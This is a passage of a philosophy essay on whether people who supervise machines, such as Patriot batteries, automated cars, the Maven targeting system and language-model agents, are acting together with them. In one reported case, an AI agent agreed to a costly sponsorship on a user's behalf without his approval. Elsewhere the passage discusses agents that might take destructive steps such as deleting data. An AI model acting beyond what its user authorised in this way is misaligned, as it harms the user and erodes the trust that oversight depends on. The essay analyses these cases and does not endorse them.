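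Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how its updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and pointed out the risk that enemies could deliberately trigger it. Frequent software updates may make the problem worse. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes in how a model is trained can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. An operator who has learned when to distrust one version may therefore be badly prepared for the next.

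### Approving targets that a machine proposes

Palantir, an American company, supplies the Maven system to the US military. Maven began in 2017 as a project for recognising objects in drone footage, and now helps staff find targets and plan attacks. It doesn't fire weapons itself, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so the directive covers a missile but not the software that suggested its target. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change".

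Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One early strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. NOTUS reported that the school had been labelled as a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. According to Newsweek, press accounts citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

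Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

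Until it does, nobody outside the inquiry can say with confidence how much the software contributed. Palantir's statement and the press accounts could both be true, because the software could have worked as intended on an old list of buildings. In that case, people would have failed to update or check the list, and some may have checked less carefully because the system seemed reliable.

Even if a person approved every target, that may not have given people much control. Witnesses made this point at a congressional hearing in September, covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each approver could have had longer, because many people can work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war. At that pace, it matters how long each approver had and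 what else they could look at. Someone who sees only the label "military facility" is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

Approving a target is different from supervising an attack. A judge who signs a search warrant decides whether the police may enter a house, but doesn't watch the search and isn't part of the search team. The person who approves a target likewise decides whether the attack goes ahead. Deciding on each target takes more than clicking a button, since a judge who signs every warrant unread has made only one decision, to trust the police, and is answerable for that. An officer who approves whatever the system proposes has similarly decided only to trust the system, and is answerable for that decision.

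Some approvals happen within a joint activity. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but the reports were wrong and the shooting wounded two American soldiers. He immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The platoon was clearly fighting together, but Ramos's approval was not what made this so. They would still have been fighting together if the snipers had fired without asking, and a distant lawyer who had approved the shot would not have been part of the platoon.

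Nyholm would presumably say that Maven collaborates with the staff who use it, because they set its goal of finding targets and can reject what it finds. He could be right that they collaborate in finding targets. But Maven suggests the particular building and the human agrees, so the initiative for the individual strike comes from the machine, the reverse of his raking example. Maven also takes no part in the attack that follows.

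### Distributed agency

In the Minab strike, analysts compiled the data, engineers built the software, officers approved the target, and a crew launched the weapon. Because actions like this have many contributors, some scholars of war think it is a mistake to ask whether the human or the machine acted. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber's *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016) treats agency as arising from a particular arrangement of people and machines, not as a property that each has separately. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) uses the term "distributed agency" for military decisions that people and AI both shape. In Bode's view, AI changes which options people consider and how much time they have to consider them, but it mostly doesn't replace people as decision-makers.

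This describes the Tornado shootdown well. An investigator who looked only at the crew's decision would overlook the broad classification criteria, the lack of communications equipment and the training, all of which made a wrong decision more likely. The account also suggests better remedies than telling crews to be more careful.

Suchman and Weber's view is less helpful for deciding who acted together. The people who wrote the Patriot's classification criteria helped shape the shootdown, and so did whoever packed the communications equipment late, but none of them was shooting down an aircraft with the crew. If everyone and everything that shapes an outcome shares in the agency, then sharing in agency is much weaker than acting together in the way that two walkers do. Nyholm needs the stronger relation, and his view also requires the machine itself to be an agent, whereas Suchman and Weber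 don't think agency belongs to the parts.

People can still be responsible when agency is distributed, even though each person can point to the rest of the arrangement. An engineer who knew that the criteria were too broad and kept quiet would be to blame for that, however many other people were involved. But we can't tell from an account of distributed agency alone which contributors are to blame, and armies usually answer that question by looking up the chain of command.

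### How a commander answers for subordinates

An officer who orders soldiers to shoot prisoners is guilty because of the order, but command responsibility applies to officers who gave no such order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if three conditions are met. First, he knew or should have known that they were committing the crimes or were about to. Second, he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or suppress the crimes or to refer them for investigation. Third, the crimes resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

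The court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba on this basis in 2016 for murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic, although he had mostly stayed in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander can do from another country. Both rulings were about what he could have done to stop his troops, and did not depend on his having taken part in the crimes.

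In 2005, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made the distinction explicit in the case of Sefer Halilović. They held that a commander is responsible for neglecting his own duty, not as though he had committed the crime himself. They also held that the gravity of his subordinates' crimes affects how serious that neglect was.

Command responsibility gives Nyholm a well-established case in which someone answers for what another agent did under their authority, and it makes this depend on control and knowledge, as his own questions about responsibility do. But it is a better model for an overseer than for a co-agent, so it does not support his claim that the officer and the robot are collaborating. A commander can be guilty of neglect without having wanted the crime or contributed anything to it except inaction. Other rules of criminal law already cover a commander who orders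 the crime or helps with it.

Command responsibility also fits machines imperfectly. It applies when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine that isn't a moral agent can't commit one. If Sparrow's aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers, there would strictly be no subordinate's crime for the officer to answer for. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for machines that keeps the conditions about control, knowledge and failure to act. It would cover an officer who left a battery in automatic mode after learning that it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, but not one who had no reason to expect the mistake, so it would not close the gap that worries Sparrow. Cases such as the scattered tanks would also remain difficult. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

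### What states have agreed at the United Nations

States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not legally binding and do not require a person to approve each attack.

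An expert group has since been drafting elements of a possible treaty, under a mandate that runs to the end of 2026. Its draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would include limits on the kinds of targets a weapon may attack and on where and for how long it may operate. A commander could therefore have a good deal of control before launch and none afterwards, whereas Nyholm's supervisor remains able to intervene.

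States disagree about how much human control to require. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, forty-two states jointly told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. The UN had wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that the talks had not achieved their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous.

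## Whether supervisor and machine share an intention

Köhler argues against Nyholm that someone could watch a machine closely, know its weaknesses and be able to stop it in time, and still not be acting together with it. He says theorists of joint action agree that two agents do something together only if they share an intention to do it, and he argues that the people and machines in Nyholm's examples needn't share one. Whether he is right depends on what it takes to share an intention, which the best-known theories disagree about.

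### Obligations and we-intentions

On one theory, people who share an intention owe something to each other. Margaret Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, imagines Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José stops, Marta, unlike a passer-by, is in a position to rebuke him and demand that he keep going. He needs her agreement to go home instead. Gilbert attributes this to a joint commitment. Each has openly shown a readiness to be committed with the other, and because they made the commitment jointly, neither can cancel it alone. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, defines a shared intention as a joint commitment to intend something "as a body", which roughly means behaving as a single person with that intention would.

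A passenger in an automated car who decides halfway to the shop to visit a friend instead can enter a new address without the car's agreement. This doesn't settle whether they share an intention, because Gilbert allows for joint activities that either party may leave at will, as when two acquaintances meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both. It also doesn't matter that the car has no wish to arrive. Marta and José would still be walking to the bank together even if Marta planned to pick a quarrel halfway and José planned to complain about his knee.

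The main obstacle to a shared intention is that the car can't owe the passenger anything. Köhler argues that only something with the capacities of a moral agent can have the obligations that come with sharing an intention. Gilbert thinks these aren't moral obligations, since people who do something wrong together have them too. But Köhler points out that they resemble moral obligations, because anyone who violates them is open to criticism.

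His argument may exclude too much, since he counts children as minimal agents. A four-year-old walking to the park with her grandmother will protest if they turn back early, and the grandmother can remind her that she promised not to ask for a lift. If they are walking together, either children can have these obligations before they are morally responsible, or acting together doesn't require such obligations. The first possibility wouldn't extend the obligations to a car, which can't make or answer a complaint.

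John Searle thinks the difference between acting together and acting side by side lies in what is in each person's mind. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Each dancer has a "we-intention", which she could express by saying "We are running to the shelter". As Köhler explains the theory, we-intentions are a basic biological phenomenon that we can't analyse in terms of ordinary intentions, so machines can't have them. He adds that dropping the claim that they are biological wouldn't help Nyholm, because if we-intentions are basic, there is no informative test for whether a car has one.

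Searle also thinks that someone can have a we-intention without a partner. If you think you are helping a stranger push a stalled car, you can have a we-intention even if the stranger is only stretching before a run. A passenger who thinks "we are driving home" might therefore have a we-intention that the car doesn't share.

### Bratman's three conditions

In one major theory, set out in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions people use to plan their own lives. The theory requires neither special obligations nor a special kind of intention, and Köhler considers it Nyholm's best hope. Bratman doesn't suppose that two people literally share one intention, as siblings share a parent. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, calls that alternative the plural subject strategy.

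In Köhler's statement of the theory, Anna and Ben share an intention to do something, such as painting a house, if and only if:

1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and Ben intends that they paint the house.
2. Each of them intends that they do so because of both of these intentions, and in accordance with subplans that mesh.
3. Both of these conditions are common knowledge between them.

A subplan is a plan for carrying out the main intention, and subplans mesh if it is possible to carry them all out. If Anna plans to paint the whole house green and Ben plans to paint it all purple, their subplans don't mesh. They can still share an intention, as long as both intend to end up with subplans that mesh. Their reasons can also differ. In an example from Bratman (2014), one painter can't stand the colour of the house and the other can't stand the mildew.

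*Objections to the Simple Theory of Joint Action* shows why the first condition isn't enough. Two strangers on a plane happen to be standing so that the two of them block the aisle. Each intends that they block it and correctly expects the other to stay put, but they aren't doing it together, as two sisters who tacitly agreed to block the aisle would be.

Even the first condition can seem impossible to meet, because intending something usually means settling that it will happen, and Anna can't settle what Ben does. Bratman replies that she can intend that they paint the house if she can count on Ben to keep intending it as long as she does. He now lists this interdependence as a separate condition, which is one reason his latest version has five.

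He also mentions special cases in which one person controls how another acts and can therefore intend that the other act that way. A passenger who can make the car go home seems to be in this position. This makes it easier for the passenger to intend that they go home, but for a reason unrelated to cooperation.

### Does the passenger in Driver meet them?

In Nyholm's case Driver, a passenger supervises a car in autopilot mode. Köhler says that we can suppose the car intends to drive to a certain address, because the passenger told it to, while the passenger intends to use the car to get home. We don't have to suppose that each intends that they drive home. On this reading, the passenger supervises just as well and the car still does everything we want from it, but the first condition isn't met, so neither are the others, which build on it.

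This may be too quick. Bratman wants to explain acting together without presupposing it, so he uses "travel together" in a neutral sense that covers two people who happen to be on the same plane. In that sense, a passenger who intends to use the car to get home normally intends that both of them get there, since he will be sitting in it. A robotaxi that keeps track of whether its passenger is on board arguably has the goal of getting both of them to the address. Köhler could reply that the passenger doesn't think of the car as part of a "we", any more than he would think of his suitcase that way.

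The second condition is a more serious problem for Nyholm. To meet it, the car would have to aim at their getting home partly because of the passenger's *intention*, but the car represents only an address. If the passenger silently decides to go to the cinema instead, the car keeps heading home. It would also head there if a toddler had happened to select the address on the screen.

However, Köhler presents the three conditions as necessary and sufficient, while Bratman claims only that his are sufficient and allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. So showing that Driver can fail these conditions doesn't prove that the passenger and the car might not be acting together. To prove this, Köhler also needs either the intuitive judgement that such a passenger is just using the car, or the premise that acting together always requires a shared intention of roughly this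 kind. The judgement seems right to many people, but some philosophers reject the premise.

### When one of them is in charge

Bratman designed his theory for small groups without a leader, such as duets and quartets. Nyholm has said elsewhere that he is thinking of collaboration within a hierarchy, so he could object that Bratman's theory addresses a different kind of case.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, extends it to groups in which somebody has authority. Some friends have sailed together before and coordinated badly in storms, so for a trip from New York to Nova Scotia they appoint one of themselves captain. They are still sailing together. The captain needs everyone's subplans to mesh, including her own, but she can achieve this by giving an order, after which the others have to adapt. On this account, two people act together under authority if they meet the following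 conditions:

- What they are doing is already a shared intentional activity, as Bratman understands it.
- One of them has authority over the other in that activity. The person in charge intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as subplans and to revise his other subplans to fit them, the subordinate intends to do so, and both of them know this.

Köhler replies that the first of these requirements contains everything missing in Driver. Authority changes how the participants' plans come to mesh, but they still have to intend that they do the thing. This seems right. Shapiro's friends had a joint trip before they had a captain, and an order can't create a joint activity by itself. If a guard orders a prisoner to sweep the yard, the prisoner may adopt the order as his plan, but the two of them aren't sweeping the yard together.

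Shapiro thinks Bratman's theory is too strict. In his example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new paint. Each of them cares only about his own wages, and Baker wouldn't mind if Charlie quit. Shapiro holds that Baker and Charlie nevertheless paint the house together, although neither intends that they paint it. Köhler notes that the theory Shapiro prefers still requires the participants to accept a shared plan, which the passenger and the car in Driver needn't have. The example is also awkward for Nyholm because Abel had the idea and gives the orders but, like the father who only watches the raking, isn't doing the job with them.

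### Köhler's two claims

Köhler claims that supervising an agent doesn't guarantee that you are acting together with it. He separately claims that most AI systems will lack the capacities needed for acting together.

The first claim still holds when the supervisor has also set the goal, because in Köhler's reading of Driver the car is already heading for an address the passenger gave it. The same is true of two human adults. Suppose a woman tells a taxi driver to take her to the station, watches the route and can ask him to stop at any time. They might share an intention, for example if the road is closed and she looks for a way round on her phone while he drives. But on a routine trip she may intend only to catch her train, and he only to earn his fare. He is heading where she wants to go because she set the goal, but she may simply be using his services.

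The second claim rests on an argument about what AI systems are for. A Google car can do its job by taking people to their destinations, without driving there *together with* them, and Köhler expected the same to be true of most AI in the near future. This is a good reason to think designers wouldn't need to build machines that can share intentions, but a weaker reason to think the machines would be unable to, since a system can have abilities its job doesn't require. Köhler doesn't deny that a machine could meet Bratman's conditions, and he takes no position on what internal workings it would need to do so.

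His 2020 prediction still looks right for automated cars and Patriot batteries, but it is less likely to hold for language-model agents. People give these agents open-ended tasks, which they do badly unless they can keep track of what the person is trying to do, suggest ways of doing it and adapt when the person objects. So designers now have a reason to build something close to the capacities he thought unnecessary. An agent with these capacities might still not share an intention with the person, because it is possible to track someone's plans closely without sharing them, as a private detective does.

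### Forcing someone into the car

Bratman's second condition is partly meant to rule out what he calls the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. You and I each intend that we go to New York, but I plan to get us there by forcing you into the boot of my car. If I do this, we aren't acting together, since I don't intend us to get there by way of your intention. Shapiro gives a similar example in which I take hold of your hands and use them to chop the vegetables. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, assumes more generally that people with a shared cooperative intention can't rationally and intentionally use physical force to make each other carry it out in a particular way.

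A driver can use force on an automated car by grabbing the wheel, but that may not make every supervised trip a trip in the mafia sense. *Objections to the Simple Theory of Joint Action* questions whether a coercive plan matters if nobody carries it out. If you get into my car willingly and we drive to New York, it is at best unclear why my earlier plan to kidnap you should prevent us from going there together. An unused brake pedal seems to matter even less, since the supervisor would prefer not to use it. A driving instructor may get through a whole lesson without touching the second set of pedals, and having them there does not make the pupil any less of a participant.

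The traveller in Driver can use this power in two quite different ways, by giving the car new instructions or by taking over. Entering a new address changes the car's goal and leaves the car to pursue it, which is a bit like a captain's order. Grabbing the wheel replaces the car's agency for a few seconds, much as I replace yours when I move your hands to chop vegetables. Nyholm counts both as supervision, but only giving new instructions looks like directing a partner.

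Still, a supervisor who works entirely through the car's own agency might just be using it. A con man who tricks you into driving him to New York depends on your intentions throughout the trip and doesn't want to change them. He isn't forcing you, but you wouldn't call him a partner if you knew what he was doing.

### A language-model agent at work

Suppose Nadia, who manages a choir, asks a language-model agent to move the membership records from a spreadsheet to a new database. The agent reads the spreadsheet and proposes to remove duplicates, import everything else and then delete the spreadsheet. Nadia tells it to keep the spreadsheet. She offers to check the duplicates herself, because the choir has two singers called J. Smith. The agent revises the plan, waits for her list, asks before it runs the import, and reports that it left out three people who had no address.

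The example is invented, but real products have similar steps. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may need approval to edit files or run commands, and that OpenAI's Codex has approval policies for riskier operations.

**Does each intend that they move the records?** Nadia's intention is up to her. She might intend that she and the agent move the records together, with her sorting out the names and the agent handling the import. Or she might intend to get the records moved and see the checking as a chore that comes with using the software. She could do and type exactly the same things in either case.

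The agent's half of the shared intention is harder to establish. The agent keeps working until the records are in the database and tries something else if an import fails, so a functionalist has reason to say that it has a goal. But the goal has to be about what both Nadia and the agent do. Bratman says that someone who intends that we do something is under rational pressure to help the other person when they need it. One test, then, is whether the agent offers to help if Nadia is slow with the names. Another is whether it treats the import as done if she runs it herself, or imports everything a second time.

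Researchers are still studying goals much simpler than one about what Nadia and the machine do together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* says that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to language model agents. It studies an agent that has to reach a target square on a grid, and finds that the agent does about as well when the task changes in ways that don't make it harder. Calling these systems agents doesn't show that they have the more complex kind of goal either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for example, defines AI agency without requiring mental states like ours.

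**Does each intend to do it by way of the other's intention and meshing subplans?** The agent dropped the deletion because Nadia objected to it, and she planned her checking around its import. The agent needn't think explicitly about her intention, because Bratman says these contents can be tacit. A person can have them by being disposed to keep track of the other's role and to react with a sort of "oh darn it!" after failing to support it. An agent could at least have the first disposition, and could correct its failures even if it felt nothing about them.

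Nadia's approval doesn't guarantee that their plans mesh. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) models such exchanges formally. In its model, a person may evaluate an AI system's suggestion and accept or reject it, but may also ignore it if their attention is low. If Nadia had clicked "approve" without noticing that the plan still included deleting the spreadsheet, the record would show that she agreed to the deletion when she hadn't. In a similar example from Shapiro, you want to deglaze a pan with water, but I secretly replace the water with wine, which you pour in. You have helped to make dinner, but not in the way you planned.

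For common knowledge, Bratman requires only that the participants can find out about each other's intentions from evidence, and that these intentions are largely out in the open. Here the plan, the changes and the approvals are all in a written conversation that both Nadia and the agent can consult. Whether the agent knows what Nadia intends depends on whether it knows anything at all. But we could check whether it acts as if it knows, such as by pointing out a change that she seems to have missed.

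Shapiro's subordinate accepts the supervisor's authority, intending to adopt her orders as subplans. Anthropic is trying to train something like this into its models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say they want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, such as an instruction to stop an action, and to help people in a way that reflects care for their deeper intentions. They add that this doesn't mean blind obedience, and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The constitution is therefore good evidence of Anthropic's aims, but not of Claude's intentions.

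The agent still fits Shapiro's description much better than a car does. A brake pedal works whatever the car's plan is, but Nadia's instruction to keep the spreadsheet works only if the agent makes it part of its plan. She could also shut the program down, which would be more like pressing the brake.

A functionalist could therefore reasonably say that Nadia and the agent share an intention, if she thinks of the task as theirs and the agent passes tests like the ones above. They would share it because of how they work together, not because she supervises the agent. She could supervise the agent just as closely while approving, step by step, a plan she had no part in making.

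### A functional illusion?

Yao doesn't think current AI systems meet Bratman's conditions. They behave as if they did, by adjusting to feedback, breaking a user's goal into steps and keeping track of a long conversation, but they don't form we-intentions, have normative commitments or take part in genuine common knowledge. Users get a "functional illusion" of shared activity, and the danger is that they will trust the system as they would a competent partner and stop checking what it does.

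In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao calls this a failure of interlocking subplans, because Heyneman had endorsed the goal but not this way of reaching it.

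The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't show that the cooperation was an illusion. A human assistant who did the same would also have failed to fit her plans to her employer's, but we wouldn't conclude that they had never worked together. Yao's own method allows for this, because it classifies each stage of an interaction separately. It uses Bratman's conditions only to find where things went wrong, so that courts can decide who is liable.

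"Functional illusion" is also a strange phrase to use about Bratman's theory. As Shapiro describes it, a shared intention is whatever set of states plays certain roles, such as coordinating the participants' actions and plans and giving them a framework for bargaining when they disagree. If an agent's states helped play those roles, a functionalist would call the shared intention real. Yao mostly asserts that AI systems lack the relevant states, citing a 2004 article that long predates those systems.

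There is a better argument for Yao's view. According to Shapiro, the states must not only play these roles but be such that they *ought* to. If Anna intends to paint the house with Ben and knowingly buys paint that clashes with his, we can criticise her for being irrational. An agent that abandons half of a joint plan may merely be malfunctioning, like a dishwasher that stops mid-cycle. But an agent that notices a conflict between its plan and the user's, and revises its plan to remove the conflict, is doing more than that. A functionalist could argue that something in that agent works as a norm of consistency. This will not satisfy people who think an agent is subject to real norms only if it can feel their force or answer for breaking them.

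Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, reject the functionalist approach altogether. They compare a playwright who works with an actor with one who has an AI tool read out the lines. The actor may not understand the whole script, but she can defer to the playwright's understanding of what they are doing, just as sailors in a storm can haul on ropes without knowing the captain's full plan. They think this deference requires mutual recognition between conscious beings. On their view, an AI system can't be a partner even if it models people perfectly, because it would only be simulating the relationship.

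If they are right about consciousness, no test of Nadia's agent could show that it shares an intention with her. Their argument depends on the premise that current systems aren't conscious and on a demanding view of joint action, not on any weakness of those systems. Someone who thinks a system can have beliefs and goals without being conscious will want to know why sharing a goal should require consciousness. One answer is that a partner has to be someone you can give reasons to, not just something that responds to them.

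Other philosophers are more open to the idea that language models have the necessary states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models meet key conditions that several theories set for representing the world. Even if they do, representing the world is only part of having an intention, which must also guide action. A model might represent that the records will be in the database by Friday because it predicts this, without being in a state that makes it work towards that outcome. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this difference in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, asking whether models have internal states that direct and plan behaviour as intentions do.

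Looking inside a model may not show whether it shares an intention with its supervisor. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs or intentions among a model's internal states are too fragile to use alone, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. But behaviour that looks cooperative can also mislead. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that worked on their own tasks and had access to a common store, which nobody had presented to them as shared. When a listing showed an agent an entry written by another agent, the agent went on to read such an entry in 213 of 215 runs in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in the other.

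These agents often succeeded by using each other's results, but nothing in the experiment showed that they intended to coordinate. Some of this behaviour also depended on a routine workflow instruction that didn't mention collaboration. Without it, three quarters of the agents running GPT-6 Astra never saved their own intermediate result after finding the store empty. The agents may have been more like the people running for shelter in Searle's park, who manage not to bump into each other, than like the dancers.

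Nadia's agent has a better claim to sharing an intention than these agents do, because it responds to what she says she wants and changes its plan to fit hers. To find out whether it is more than a good imitation of a partner, researchers would have to vary her plans in ways its instructions don't cover and see whether it still supports her part of the work. Yao's main practical proposal, which could be adopted before the results are known, would require an agent to describe any high-risk action, such as a large payment, and get the user's confirmation first. That would have been good advice in Davos even if Heyneman had only been using a tool.

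## Less demanding accounts of acting together

Köhler's reply to Nyholm assumes that acting together requires a shared intention. Small children cast some doubt on this. A two-year-old can put away toys with her father, picking up the ones he misses, but it is doubtful that she has intentions about his intentions, as Bratman's conditions seem to require. If she can act with him anyway, perhaps a machine can act with its supervisor. Several philosophers have proposed accounts that would allow this, but these accounts help Nyholm only if supervising a machine, perhaps combined with setting its goal, counts as taking part in what it does.

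### A partner that reasons only about means

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby first reject two theories that would exclude machines from joint action. The first is Donald Davidson's view that nobody can have a belief or desire in isolation. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, you must also believe that coffee is a liquid and understand what pouring is, among other things, so only creatures with a large and coherent set of attitudes can act intentionally. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and animals seem to take part in joint activities without such a set. The second theory is Searle's view that minds are biological, which they answer much as a functionalist would.

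They conclude that there is a middle ground between working with another adult and using a hammer, which they call minimal joint action. It is asymmetric because the human and the machine meet different conditions. The machine must act with some independence, learn from experience and react to social cues. It can be very good at finding ways to reach a goal, but it cannot choose, evaluate or reconsider the goal, which its designer or user sets.

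A passenger can therefore expect an automated car to slow down for a cyclist, because it aims to avoid collisions, but she shouldn't expect it to suggest staying at home because the shop is closed. Strasser and Wilby call this way of predicting a machine's behaviour the "AI-stance". It means treating the machine as rational about means, within the domain its designers built it for, but as having nothing to contribute about ends.

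The description fits an automated car quite well, at least if the car learns from its journeys and responds to cues such as a pedestrian's wave. It fits a Patriot battery less well, since the battery applies criteria its designers wrote and doesn't respond to social cues. Language-model agents fit awkwardly because they can question the task they have been given, and so may have something to contribute about which ends to pursue.

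Strasser and Wilby argue against calling all of this tool use mainly on the grounds that some machines act and don't merely behave. But Köhler grants that the car is an agent and still thinks the passenger is using it. Showing that machines can act removes one obstacle to their being partners, but it doesn't show that they are.

Rejecting these two theories also doesn't justify their suggestion that we should assume by default that some machines can take part in joint action, because Bratman's theory is still available. They rely on it themselves when they say that collaborators must both intend the end. Yet they admit that it is unclear whether any existing machine can intend an end. Their solution is to have the human intend the end while the machine works out how to achieve it. That may be a useful description of the arrangement, but it could equally describe a person using the machine.

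On this account, supervision contributes little to whether a human and a machine act together. A passenger asleep in a robotaxi has supplied the goal just as much as a driver watching the road. The better the machine is at choosing means, the more sense it makes for the human to defer to it. Strasser and Wilby point out that people may react too slowly to intervene, and that someone who can't predict what the machine will do may deserve a smaller share of the responsibility. They are also willing to assign the machine some moral responsibility within its domain. If Nyholm relied on this account to show collaboration, he would therefore weaken his case that the humans are the responsible ones.

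### Lifting a piano

*Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (Miller, 2025) presents a theory that requires less than Bratman's but is more precise than Strasser and Wilby's. Its central idea is the collective end. A collective end is one that several individuals each have, that a single outcome would achieve for all of them, and that each has only because the others have it too.

Two men lifting a piano onto a truck have a collective end, because neither can get it there alone. Two soldiers shooting at a drone that is attacking them have the same end, but it may not be a collective one. Either could destroy the drone alone, so each would aim to do so whatever the other wanted.

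Two people's actions make up a joint action, on this theory, if and only if:

1. Each person intentionally does his own part.
2. Each does his part if, and only if, he believes that the other has done, is doing or will do his.
3. Each does his part in order to achieve the same end.
4. They mutually and truly believe that both are doing their parts.
5. They mutually and truly believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

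The piano lifters must therefore know something about each other's ends, but neither has to intend that the other's intention plays a role. Even so, Miller thinks robots fail these conditions because they have no beliefs or intentions, only functions that people programmed into them.

Miller therefore introduces a weaker notion for machines. If a robot takes one end of the piano, the man acts to achieve his goal while the robot performs its function, and both are fulfilled once the piano is on the truck. Miller calls this a "joint doing", which he considers analogous to joint action but not strictly an example of it.

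An automated trip seems to have the right kind of outcome, since the passenger wants to be at the shop, the car has the function of getting there, and arriving satisfies both. It is harder to say what part the passenger plays. The piano stays on the pavement if the man lets go of his end, but a robotaxi gets to the shop even if its passenger falls asleep.

It is more plausible that a Level 2 driver is doing something. Some cars stop steering if the driver looks away for too long, and a sensible driver takes her hands off the wheel only if the car is steering. Each one's part therefore depends on the other's, which resembles the interdependence that Miller requires. Watching the road would be the driver's part, as lifting one end is when two people carry a piano. This is probably the best support that Nyholm can get from the theory.

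The same reasoning applies to lawnmowers. Many have a bar on the handle that you have to keep squeezing to keep the engine running, so the blades turn only as long as you do your part. A short lawn satisfies both your end and the mower's function. If you and the mower are engaged in a joint doing, then joint doings are too common to show that a driver and a car are partners. This isn't a problem for Miller, who says that robots are, or ought to be, instruments under human control, and who sees no conflict between using a machine and having a joint doing with it.

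The theory also implies that there is more of a joint doing in Patriot's semi-automatic mode than in its automatic mode, although the crew supervise the battery in both. This is because the battery can't launch a missile in semi-automatic mode until the crew order it to, whereas in automatic mode they may contribute to a launch only by not preventing it.

### Can one of the pair be in charge?

Miller also considers two robots that lift the piano without human help. He lists several things that seem to be true of them:

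- What they do is interdependent and serves the same function.
- They adjust to each other.
- Neither is merely assisting the other.
- Neither is under the other's direction.
- They aren't just doing separate jobs one after the other, as they would be if one robot carried pianos to the truck and the other loaded whatever it found there.
- Neither of them chose its function.

If doing something together requires that neither party direct the other, a supervised machine and its supervisor can't do anything together. The passenger in an automated car tells it where to go and can overrule it on the way. The requirement would rule out Nyholm's view that the trip is a collaboration because the passenger gives the car its goal.

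The requirement would be implausible as a general rule about acting together. If one of two removal men is the foreman and decides when they lift, they are still carrying the piano together. Miller is willing to suppose that some actions of an officer and her subordinates, or a manager and his staff, are joint actions. He also doesn't repeat the list when he turns to a human and a robot, so he may have meant it only to describe two equal machines.

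However, Miller gives a reason why the foreman example might not carry over to machines. Having authority over someone is different from being able to cause them to do things. An officer has a right to give certain orders and her subordinates have a duty to follow them, and Miller thinks that such rights and duties usually depend on moral ones. Robots have no duties, so nobody can have authority over them in this sense. If this is right, the supervisor of a car isn't like a foreman, because entering an address merely causes the car to go there, whereas a workmate who is told to lift can recognise that it is his job to do so.

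Nyholm could reply that only some kinds of direction matter. Suppose a woman tells a robot to load a piano and then picks up the other end. She has directed it to do the job, but as they lift, it adjusts to the piano's tilt without her telling it how. A reasonable version of the requirement would only forbid directing the robot's part while the robot is carrying it out. A driver who chooses a destination and watches the road would meet this requirement, but a driver who grabs the wheel would interrupt what they are doing together.

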